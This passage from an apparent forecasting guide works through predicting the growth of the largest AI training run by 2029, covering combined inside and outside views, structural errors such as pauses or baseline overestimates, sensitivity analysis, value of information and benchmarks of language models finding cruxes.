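Combining the two views factor by factor gives 1.55 ± 0.23, compared with 1.53 ± 0.26 for combining their totals, where the figures after ± are standard deviations and all errors are independent. The smaller error comes from weighting the inside view heavily for chip supply, where it is strong, and weighting the two views about equally for the other factors. If each view had the same weight for every factor, both methods would give the same median.

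The gain is small, and combining the two views factor by factor has risks. If the forecaster leaves out a factor, the total can be wrong even when every listed factor is right. The trend in the total includes the effects of missing factors and of changes in the factors that offset one another. The safest approach is to combine the views by factor only where a factor has its own evidence, and to keep the trend in the total for a comparison at the end. Using that trend in both steps would count it twice.

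### What to do about a large gap

In the made-up case, the views differ by 0.5, or a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.58, so a gap of 0.5 is unsurprising. If the inside view were 0.4 instead of 1.4, the gap would be 1.5, and a gap at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time if both ranges were right. Averaging the views in that case would hide a mistake in at least one of them.

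When the outside and inside views disagree, the forecaster should first check that both use the same dates, baseline and definitions, and then find the factor responsible for any remaining difference. It also helps to apply the inside view to an earlier date and see whether it would have predicted the growth that followed.

For the running question, the trend since 2018 gives 73-fold growth and the inside view gives 31-fold, a factor of 2.4 apart. Training time more than explains this gap. If it kept growing at its past rate, it would multiply compute by 3.6 over three years, but the inside view allows for only 1.2, a factor of three less. The evidence that training time has leveled off favors the inside view.

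### A combined forecast

The outside view's adjusted forecast has a median of 50 and a range of 6 to 400. The inside view has a median of 31 and, allowing for links between its factors, a range of 5.5 to 170. Equal weights are reasonable because the inside view has better evidence on training time, but not on the share of a company's chips that goes into one run.

An equal mixture of the outside and inside views gives a median of about 40 and an 80% range of about 6 to 270. Precision weighting would give nearly the same median but a range of 10 to 140, which is too narrow because the two views share much of their evidence.

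## Listing what could make the forecast wrong

The 80% range of the combined forecast covers only the mistakes that someone thought of when setting it, so the forecaster should now look for ways the forecast could be badly wrong.

### Input error and structural error

Input error comes from putting wrong values into a correct formula. If the world's computing stock grows 12-fold by the end of 2029 instead of the assumed 15-fold, the inside view will be 25% too high. The formula itself can also leave out or misdescribe something decisive, which is called structural error. If governments banned training runs above a certain size, for example, better estimates of the chip supply would not correct the forecast.

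Ranges on the factors account only for input error. A simulation can draw 10,000 values for each factor and never produce a ban if the forecaster didn't consider one. The two kinds of error can overlap, since a forecaster could also treat a ban as an extremely low value for the share of a company's chips used in one training run.

In *Lecture 11*, from a university forecasting course, Steinhardt (2024) suggests looking for structural errors by brainstorming answers to the question "If this estimate is totally off, why is that?" Steinhardt warns that forecasters can easily concentrate on the numbers, although structural errors sometimes matter more.

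### The UK's Omicron peak

The lecture's example uses information available on 21 December 2021, when the Omicron variant of Covid was spreading quickly in Britain. The task was to forecast the day on which the seven-day average of Covid patients in UK hospitals would peak. Steinhardt used this formula:

days until the peak = log₂(*N* ÷ 2*N*₀) × *t* + lag

*N*₀ is the number of Omicron cases so far, about 200,000. *N* is the number the whole wave would produce, about 6.7 million, assuming strain on hospitals would end it. The logarithm is the number of doublings left until half of those cases have occurred, which is 4.1. With a doubling time *t* of 2.4 days, that takes about 10 days. The lag adds 12 days, nine for hospital numbers to follow cases and three for the seven-day average to catch up. The total is 22 days, which gives a date of 12 January.

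To account for input error, Steinhardt gave each input a range with a 70% chance of containing the true value, then worked out how far each range could move the forecast date.

| Input | Estimate | 70% range | Effect on the date, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases so far | 200,000 | 150,000–250,000 | −0.8 to +1.0 |
| Total cases | 6.7 million | 5–13 million | −1.0 to +2.3 |
| Doubling time | 2.4 days | 2.0–3.3 days | −1.6 to +3.7 |
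| Lag | 12 days | 9–14 days | −3 to +2 |

The rule for independent errors gives the combined range:

earlier: √(0.8² + 1.0² + 1.6² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 days

later: √(1.0² + 2.3² + 3.7² + 2²) ≈ 4.9 days

The 70% range therefore runs from about 8 to 17 January. Applying the rule to each side separately isn't strictly valid, but Steinhardt thought it gave a decent rough estimate.

The brainstorming question then produced three structural cases.

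| What could be wrong | Effect on the date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity ends the wave, after 17 million cases or more | 5 days later | 15% |
| Cases double every 1.5 days | 4 days earlier | 15% |
| People become just careful enough to hold cases level, so the peak is long and flat | 12 days later | 10% |

The doubling-time case is an input error too large for the range in the earlier table. Some articles had suggested a doubling time of 1.5 days, so its effect was worth checking.

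Steinhardt combined everything by judgment. The final forecast had a median of 13 January, with a 25% chance of 7 January or earlier, a 25% chance of 18 January or later, and a 10% chance of 24 January or later. A mechanical mixture would instead give the main forecast a weight of 60% and shift it by the listed number of days in the other three cases. The corresponding chances would then be about 15%, 22% and 7%, so Steinhardt's judgment made the forecast wider, mostly on the early side.

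The peak came on 13 January, according to the Metaculus question *When will the UK’s pre-March 2022 peak 7-day moving average* (2021). The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 17 January, but the question had closed three weeks before Steinhardt made the forecast.

Steinhardt got the date right even though part of the reasoning was wrong. Steinhardt thought hospitals might have 70,000 Covid patients at the peak, but Metaculus' *What will be the UK’s peak 7-day moving average* (2021) gives 19,700. Omicron was much less deadly than expected. About 8.3 million people had confirmed infections, which suggests that 16 million or more caught the virus, so immunity probably did more than hospital strain to end the wave.

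The date hardly moved because the formula uses the logarithm of the total number of cases. Raising that total from 6.7 to 8.3 million adds about a third of a doubling, or less than a day. A forecast of the number of hospital patients based on the same reasoning would have been more than three times too high. The running question doesn't dampen errors this way, because its factors are multiplied together and halving any one of them halves the answer.

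Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster who commented on the lecture, thought that the input ranges were a little narrow but that the structural cases made up for it. Yagudin's main criticism was that the method left out the core step of becoming less confused about how the technology works. When forecasting progress in cultured meat, Yagudin spent a long time studying the production process and its technical limits before listing any considerations. Without that work, a list tends to fill up with events like war and recession, which could upset almost any forecast.

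### Today's record may be wrong

A forecaster can easily spend weeks on future growth and never question the starting figure. Anthropic gave a reason to question it in December 2026, when a post by Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The post added that many had used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media.

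Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. It told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

A reply by Nesov to backslashN shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training data for each one:

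6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered these figures to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each:

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of parameters affects the total twice, because a larger model also gets more data. If an estimate is 1.4 times too high for parameters and 2 times too high for tokens per parameter, the total is about four times too high. The new figures are also guesses, which Nesov chose to fit the disclosure.

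Anthropic's disclosure gives no figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sets the baseline. Its word "most" also allows for larger Claude models, and Nesov thinks Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 exceeded 10²⁶. Still, the disclosure makes a large error in the baseline more plausible. The baseline is also a record, the highest of many uncertain estimates, so it is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

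If the figure for Astra is four times the true value, Grok 4 would hold the record at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the baseline would be double the true value. If the record then grew 40-fold, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but dividing by the old baseline would show only 20-fold growth. The error would cancel if outsiders also overestimated the 2029 run by a factor of two. It would also disappear if the forecaster agreed in advance to divide by whatever is the best estimate of today's record when the forecast is scored.

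Overestimates for recent models would also make the past trend too steep. In an extreme case, the estimates at the end of the eight-year record would be four times too high and those at the start would be correct. Growth would then be about 3.5-fold a year (4.17 ÷ 4^(1/8)) instead of 4.17-fold, and the three-year multiple would fall from 73 to 43. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the disclosure covers only one company's models.

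Both the outside and the inside view assume that developers will keep wanting larger runs, and Kaplan's explanation gives a reason to doubt this. Better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. Compute would still be valuable for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

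They probably will for a while. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would beat Astra. But Nesov previously expected 6 × 10²⁷ for a leading model in 2027.

### What counts as training compute

The answer to the running question depends on how Epoch AI counts operations. Epoch AI counts both pretraining and later training, including reinforcement learning, but leaves out the compute that other models use to generate synthetic data. In 2025 it reported that the compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that took a tenth as much compute as pretraining would match it within five months. If reinforcement learning makes up half of the total in 2029, a rule that excluded it would halve the answer.

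Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European Union's AI Act already does, would push the answer up. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating that data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining.

Number formats could have a larger effect even if the counting rule stays the same, because Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the recorded compute on most chips, and Nesov puts the factor at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Counting is therefore more likely to push recorded compute above the forecast than below it.

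### Noise and changes in growth

One late run could change the answer, and developers do postpone runs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A similar delay in late 2029 could push a record run past the deadline. Competition can also lead a company to choose a smaller run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to do enough experiments and collect enough data to scale up GPT-5's later training to match GPT-4.5's total compute.

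The outside view already allows for this kind of noise, and both views allow for somewhat faster or slower growth. The list needs a separate entry only for growth that neither view covers. For example, AI might speed up the economy so much that companies could afford far more chips. A return to fivefold growth would give a multiple of 125, about three times the median forecast.

### Chips used for something else

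Companies could keep buying chips and still stop making their largest training runs much larger. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives illustrative figures for a company that deliberately slows down. Without the slowdown, research to make models more capable takes 66% of the company's compute. With the slowdown, that research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. If the largest run kept its share of research compute, it would be about 0.3 times the size it would otherwise have been.

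Strong customer demand could have a similar effect without any agreement. Outsiders may soon be able to see such a shift, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute.

### Money and chip supply

If funding became scarce and chip sales stayed at their 2027 level through 2028 and 2029, the world's computing stock would grow only 5.5-fold in three years instead of about 16-fold, leaving it 0.35 times as large as it would otherwise be.

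A supply shock is an interruption in making or delivering chips, caused for example by a war or an earthquake near the main factories. If none of the new chips due in 2029 arrived, the stock would grow about 6-fold, or 0.4 times as much as expected. The leading company could offset part of either loss by using more of its existing chips for one run.

### Laws and agreed pauses

Limits on AI development are now a serious possibility. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. Under his proposal, a company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

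Such a limit on loss might shrink the largest pretraining run over time, because better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute. But Kaplan objects, according to 机器之心, that developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models. That can work well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning counts toward training compute, so the total could keep rising despite the limit.

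A full pause would have a clearer effect. The main forecast of 40-fold growth in three years is about 3.4-fold a year. A worldwide halt in mid-2028 would leave the record at about six times today's (3.4^1.5), or 0.15 times the main forecast.

Amodei supports laws to pace AI development but called stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a "speed limit" among the proposals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. For the forecast, a pause in one country would matter less than a worldwide one, because a developer elsewhere could still break the record.

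### Mixing the list with the forecast

The last entry is a record run that nobody discloses. If the gap resembled the one between Astra and Grok 4, the largest known run in 2029 would be about half the size of the secret one. The table lists the entries together with made-up probabilities. These are lower than the chance that each event happens at all, because the main forecast's ranges already allow for milder versions of these events.

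| Possibility | Direction | Multiplies the answer by | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline too high | Down | 0.5 | 5% |
| Changed definition or number format | Up | 2 | 10% |
| Year-to-year noise | Either | Already in the range | |
| Growth faster than either view anticipates | Up | 3 | 5% |
| Compute moved to customers or experiments | Down | 0.3 | 10% |
| Funding stop | Down | 0.35 | 4% |
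| Chip supply shock | Down | 0.4 | 3% |
| Law or agreed pause | Down | 0.15 | 5% |
| Largest run undisclosed | Down | 0.5 | 3% |
| None of these | | 1 | 55% |

To combine the list with the main forecast, the computer draws a multiple from the forecast, picks one row at random according to the rows' probabilities, and multiplies the draw by that row's factor. For example, a draw of 60 becomes 21 if the row is a funding stop. Including the list lowers the median from about 40 to 32 and the bottom of the 80% range from about 6 to 4, while the top stays at about 270. The chance that the record grows less than fivefold rises from 8% to 13%.

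This mixture allows only one entry to happen at a time, but a war could both interrupt the chip supply and frighten investors, which would lower the bottom of the range further. The range also doesn't account for surprises missing from the list, so a forecaster might widen it a little more.

Six of the eight entries with probabilities lower the forecast. This may be partly because obstacles are easier to imagine than lucky breaks, such as the rapid growth in power supply that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate missed. It is worth asking Steinhardt's question twice, supposing first that the forecast turned out ten times too high and then ten times too low.

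## Finding the uncertainty most worth reducing

Including the listed possible errors, the 80% range for the running question is about 4 to 270. A forecaster with another week could study chip factories, company finances or the length of training runs, but much of that work would hardly narrow the range. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer depends on each input. The simplest version takes a few minutes with a calculator, and the most demanding requires knowing what someone will do with the forecast.

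### Moving one factor at a time

The forecaster sets every factor to its median, then moves one factor to the bottom and then the top of its range, noting the answer each time. The table shows the results for the inside view, which has a median of 31, based on the made-up ranges from earlier.

| Factor | Answer at the bottom of its range | Answer at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Portion of the company's chips in one run | 10 | 92 |
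| World computing stock | 19 | 49 |
| Training time | 19 | 48 |
| Leading company's share | 20 | 47 |

Forecasters often draw these results as a tornado chart, a funnel-shaped stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. The chart is a quick way to find the inputs that hardly matter.

*A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (Johnson, Woodcock and colleagues, 2019) points out that the chart depends on an arbitrary choice of low and high values and can mislead when an input's effect isn't steady. In the earlier chip example, the scarcer of packaging and memory limits output, so raising packaging alone from 15-fold to 24-fold growth leaves output at 15-fold. The chart would show no benefit from extra packaging, even though it would increase output whenever memory was also plentiful.

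### Variance shares

A better measure uses the whole range of every factor at once. Let *Y* be the logarithm of the answer and *X* the logarithm of one factor. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of *Y*, and its expected squared error is the variance of *Y*. A forecaster who learns *X* can switch to the mean of *Y* for that value of *X*, written E[*Y*|*X*]. The expected squared error is then the average variance that remains, E[Var(*Y*|*X*)]. A standard identity connects the two:

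Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*X*])

Learning *X* therefore cuts the expected squared error by Var(E[*Y*|*X*]). Dividing that by Var(*Y*) gives the factor's variance share, *s*. For a product of independent factors, *s* is the factor's squared half-width divided by the sum of all factors' squared half-widths.

The width of the range depends on the square root of the variance, so removing a variance share of *s* narrows the range, on a log scale, by

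1 − √(1 − *s*)

The table applies this to Epoch AI's 80% ranges for the past growth of training compute.

| Factor | Half-width squared | Variance share | Narrowing if known exactly | Share of past growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 0.131 | 51% | 30% | 41% |
| Training time | 0.111 | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 0.016 | 6% | 3% | 27% |

Chip speed produced more than a quarter of the growth but accounts for very little of the uncertainty, because its trend is the best measured of the three factors. A forecaster who researched the factors in order of their contribution to growth would spend too much time on it. Learning the growth in the number of chips removes half the variance but narrows the forecast range by only 30%. Halving the range requires removing 75% of the variance.

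These shares describe uncertainty about the past. In the inside view of the next three years, the portion of its chips that a company puts into one run accounts for 67% of the variance, and the other three factors account for between 9% and 12% each. Knowing that portion exactly would narrow the range by 42%. If it equaled its median, for example, the range would shrink from 8–120 to about 14–67.

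The shares change when the factors are correlated. Suppose again that the world stock, the company's share and the portion in one run are correlated at 0.5 with one another. The variance share of the world stock rises from 12% to about 50%, because a forecaster who learned that the stock was larger would also raise the estimates of the other two. The shares add up to well over 100%, since the information gained from learning each factor overlaps. If the logarithms follow bell curves, a factor's variance share is the square of its correlation with the answer, which a forecaster can calculate from the draws of a simulation.

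### Sobol indices

On a log scale, the effect of one factor in a product doesn't depend on the values of the others. Other formulas have interactions. Packaging, for example, matters more when memory is plentiful. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure such effects. An input's first-order index is its variance share. Its total-effect index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except that input:

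E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*)] ÷ Var(*Y*)

When the inputs are independent, any difference between an input's first-order and total-effect indices comes from interactions. For chip output, packaging and memory each have a first-order index of about 43% and a total-effect index of about 57%. Their first-order indices add up to 85% of the variance, and the interaction between them accounts for the other 15%. An input can safely stay at its median if its total-effect index is near zero, but a low first-order index is not enough.

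Calculating a first-order index directly is slow. It might take a million simulations for each input, with 1,000 run at each of 1,000 fixed values of that input. Johnson and colleagues need only one ordinary set of simulations. They fit a curve that predicts the output from a single input, and the variance of the fitted values estimates Var(E[*Y*|*X*]). This takes two lines of R code.

### What information is worth to a decision-maker

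Information has value to someone making a decision only if it might change what they do, whereas under the measures so far, any reduction in error counts as useful. *Value of Information* (2017) defines three versions of this value, each an expected improvement in the outcome of the best decision. The expected value of perfect information is the improvement from knowing everything relevant, the expected value of partial perfect information is the improvement from knowing one input exactly, and the expected value of sample information is the improvement from a particular study, which usually leaves some doubt.

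Suppose a made-up company must decide in 2027 whether to build a very large power site. It will gain $3 billion if the training record grows more than 100-fold by the end of 2029 and lose $2 billion if it doesn't. The combined forecast puts the chance of such growth at about 25%, so building has an expected value of

0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 2 = −$0.75 billion

and the company should not build. With perfect information it would build only in the 25% of cases where that pays off, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 3 = $0.75 billion. No research on this question could be worth more than that.

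Now suppose the company could find out whether a leading developer plans to put an unusually large share of its chips into one run. There is a 30% chance that the developer has such a plan. If it does, the probability of 100-fold growth rises to 60%; otherwise it falls to 10%. The company would build only if it learned that the plan exists, in which case building would have an expected value of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = $1 billion. The information is therefore worth 0.3 × 1 = $0.3 billion.

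An unreliable source is worth far less. If its report is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, the information is worth $30 million, because the company would sometimes build when it shouldn't. Information about chip sales might be worth nothing. If good sales raised the probability of 100-fold growth to 35% and poor sales lowered it to 15%, the company wouldn't build either way.

Builders, investors and regulators can therefore rank the same uncertainties differently. A forecaster who doesn't know who will use the forecast can instead use variance shares, which Johnson and colleagues derive as the value of information for someone who only wants an accurate estimate.

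### Epoch AI's forecast of the number of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a useful example of sensitivity analysis in a real forecast. It covers "notable" models, which include those that are highly cited, widely used or the best at some task. The forecast has six inputs:

- the cost of the computing hardware for the largest training run
- the performance per dollar of that hardware
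- the length of the largest run
- the total number of notable models released each year
- the number of models near the frontier, meaning those with more than 10% of the largest run's compute
- the way training compute has historically varied between models

The first three give the size of the largest run. Epoch AI then took the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest and adjusted it so that the chosen number of models fell near the frontier. It drew a year's worth of models from that distribution and counted how many exceeded a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

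Three of the inputs varied between scenarios. The median scenario continued past trends. The conservative one assumed that investment would level off after disappointing progress, and the aggressive one assumed that investors would expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| Values for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
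| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Forecast: models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI lowered its original investment figures after adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and finding the total for 2030 unreasonably high in two scenarios. It cut the hardware cost from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario, and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. After the cut, the median scenario needed about 50 gigawatts for training, half of the power use projected for all AI in other forecasts. The aggressive scenario still needed 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI called plausible but unlikely.

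The scenarios specified spending on only the largest run, but in the median scenario all the runs together used about five times as much compute as that run. No sensitivity chart would have revealed this problem. Inputs that look reasonable individually can imply an impossible total, so the total is worth checking before ranking the inputs.

Epoch AI measured sensitivity by moving one input at a time between its extremes and recording the change in the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The distribution of compute between models and the total number of models consistently mattered. Investment mattered less, and hardware performance and training time hardly mattered.

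The explanation given for that last result doesn't match the scenarios. According to the text, hardware performance and training time are uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, and investment in 2030 by a factor of about 300. But investment in the scenarios ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of only 33, and even the original $2 trillion would make it only 67. Investment still has the widest range of the three, but by a smaller margin. On a log scale, a 33-fold range is 1.5 times as wide as a 10-fold range, while a 300-fold range would be 2.5 times as wide.

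### How the ranking changes with the question

The number of models near the frontier had a large effect on Epoch AI's forecasts for the early years but relatively little by 2030. In 2025, only the largest models could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the number that did depended on how many developers were close to the record. By 2030, training runs of that size would be ordinary and most models above the threshold would be far from the frontier, so the count would depend more on the total number of models.

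A higher threshold makes the frontier important again. The aggressive scenario has the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 and the median scenario in 2028, while the conservative scenario has none until 2029. For the largest run alone, as in the running question, the three inputs about other models drop out entirely. Investment then accounts for 54% of the variance if hardware performance and training time each span a factor of 10, and 84% if each spans a factor of 3. (This is a rough guide, since it treats the extremes of all three inputs as equally unlikely.)

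The uncertainty most worth reducing also depends on the time horizon. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error variance of a forecast *h* years ahead, based on *m* years of data, is proportional to *h* + *h*²/*m*. The second term comes from uncertainty about the trend. With eight years of data, it makes up 11% of the variance for a one-year forecast, 27% for three years and 56% for ten. Better data on past growth would therefore help a ten-year forecast much more than a three-year one.

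The ranking also depends on the formula. Kumar and Manning forecast the same kind of count by projecting the world's total AI compute, not investment in the largest run. They assigned 30–40% of that compute to training released models and assumed that the largest model would take 5–50% of the training compute. Their median was 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. They list the largest model's share among their main uncertainties and warn that low values can change the results substantially. That share has no direct counterpart among Epoch AI's six inputs, so someone who studied only one forecast could miss a question that mattered in the other.

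An input can also look unimportant because its range is too narrow. Kumar and Manning had two estimates for the growth of AI compute, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, which produced a central rate of 4.1, and then varied that rate with a standard deviation of 0.5. After four years, the two estimates lead to amounts of compute that differ by a factor of 12, but the simulation almost never used the higher one because it is more than four standard deviations from the center.

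Johnson and colleagues recommend starting with generously wide ranges for this reason. If an input has a low variance share even with a wide range, the forecaster can safely ignore it. If it has a high share, further research will show whether the range was too wide.

### What an hour of research can achieve

An important factor isn't always the best one to study. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical version of a real model that estimates how many deaths São Paulo could prevent each year by changing how people travel. The first estimate was 189 deaths, with a standard deviation of 196. For each uncertain input, they calculated what share of the estimate's variance it accounted for and guessed how many days it would take to find better data.

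| Input | Variance share | Days of work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of air pollution that comes from traffic | 48% | 5 |
| Background air pollution | 15% | 5 |
| Breathing rate while walking | 7.5% | 3 |
| Breathing rate while cycling | 0.4% | 2 |

With a budget of ten days, they chose to research traffic's share of pollution and the background level. They searched for published estimates, including figures from other cities, and combined them statistically. The standard deviation fell 32%, to 132. Perfect knowledge of both inputs would have cut it by a little under 40%, if their effects add up, so the research achieved most of the possible reduction.

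Research on AI companies is unlikely to go as well. The next table repeats the comparison for the inside view of the running question. The figures for what research could achieve are made up. The last column is in percentage points of the forecast's total variance.

| Factor | Variance share | Part of that share research could remove | Hours | Variance removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 12% | 40% | 5 | 1.0 |
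| World computing stock | 12% | 50% | 10 | 0.6 |
| Leading company's share | 9% | 30% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Portion of its chips in one run | 67% | 10% | 40 | 0.2 |

The largest uncertainty, the portion of chips used in one run, ranks last because companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips. On these numbers, the forecaster should study training time and the world stock first. But all 65 hours of work would remove only about 20% of the variance and narrow the range by 11%, so it may be better to stop early. If AI companies began to publish how they allocate their compute, and that removed half of the uncertainty about the portion used in one run, the range would narrow by 18% with almost no work from the forecaster.

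Research can't remove all of the uncertainty yet, because no company has decided what to train in 2029, but waiting will help. A forecast made a year later would look two years ahead and use nine years of data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, its error variance would fall from 4.125 to 2.44 times *s*² (where *s* is now the yearly noise). That would narrow the range by 23%, twice the gain from the made-up 65 hours. Someone who can put off a decision for a year may do better to wait than to pay for research, but the builder of a data center for late 2029 can't wait that long.

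### Cruxes for yes-or-no questions

When the forecast is a probability, the uncertainties are usually events or facts instead of factors. A sub-question is a crux if its answer would change the forecast and forecasters disagree about it. Researchers measure how informative a sub-question is by the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

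Its unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If a sub-question has probability *q* of a yes, and the main probability would become *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no, the value of information is

H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀)

The table returns to the made-up power site and the 25% chance of 100-fold growth.

| Sub-question | Chance of yes | Chance of 100-fold growth after yes | After no | Value in bits | Value to the builder |
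|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer plan an unusually large run? | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.192 | $300 million |
| Will chip sales be strong? | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.039 | none |
| Will there be a worldwide pause? | 5% | 1% | 26% | 0.018 | none |

A pause would almost rule out 100-fold growth, but whether one will happen is the least valuable question to investigate because a pause is very unlikely. People tend to overlook this. When the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find cruxes, the experts often proposed dramatic, unlikely events instead of more likely, less dramatic ones.

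Those interviews were part of a test in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen on the way to a final outcome, with a new probability of the outcome after each event. The outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) for about an hour each. They asked each person for events, usually at three dates before 2100, that had at least a 10% chance and would greatly change the person's estimate.

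The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They estimated how likely a yes was and how a yes would change the probability they gave to extinction. The researchers compared these questions with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

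Even the best questions left most of the uncertainty unresolved. The top question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, reduced the raters' uncertainty by 6.3% on average. The best question from the forecasting sites reduced it by 0.28%. With only eight raters, one person's strong opinion could raise a question's rank. All eight also thought extinction from AI was very unlikely, at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of more worried experts ranked some questions quite differently. The results also depend on how people expected to change their minds, and they may react differently if the events happen.

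When two forecasters disagree, McCaslin and colleagues suggest a related measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a sub-question should reduce their disagreement. A question can be informative for both forecasters without bringing them closer together if both would revise their forecasts in the same direction.

### Can language models find the cruxes?

Asking a language model takes less work than conducting two dozen interviews. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tested whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on. The researchers had models forecast each of 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions many times, and used other prompts to find the factual points on which the forecasts differed. They compared these points with the cruxes that models had named without seeing any of the forecasts.

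The two sets had little in common. The researchers grouped similar cruxes and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both sets. For basketball, 13% of groups contained both, compared with 39% when they shuffled the labels at random. For the Metaculus questions, the figures were 40% and 71%. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model listed the company's cash reserves as a crux in advance, but its forecasts could also differ on how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered. Asking for more specific cruxes did not increase the overlap. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came closer to the full set but still missed many.

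This result is a reason to run several forecasts and compare them before deciding what to research. It is weaker evidence that the cruxes named in advance were bad, because the study counted every disagreement equally, however little it affected the forecast, and a false assumption shared by every forecast would not have appeared as a disagreement. The tests also used fairly small models, and for the Metaculus questions, the model naming the cruxes was not given any of the search results that the forecasts used.

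*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested cruxes against real changes in belief. The researchers took 293 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and gave eight language models the same news articles about each one. Each model wrote a sub-question meant to resolve within a particular 30-day period. Another model identified when the sub-question had resolved, and the researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

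A market shows only what happens after the answer that actually came, so nobody can see how the price would have moved after the other one. The researchers therefore scored each move from *p* to *p*′ as

*p*′ log₂(*p*′ ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′) ÷ (1 − *p*))

and averaged the scores over many questions. If prices are well calibrated, the expected score equals the value of information. In the power-site example, a move from 25% to 60% scores 0.395 and a move from 25% to 10% scores 0.105. Weighting these by their chances of 30% and 70% gives 0.192 bits, the same figure as before.

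The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, which corresponds to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. Choosing a moment at random averaged 0.007 bits (a move to about 55%), and choosing the best moment with hindsight averaged 0.129 bits (a move to about 71%). Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. The hindsight figure isn't a realistic target, because it includes noise and surprises that nobody could have predicted.

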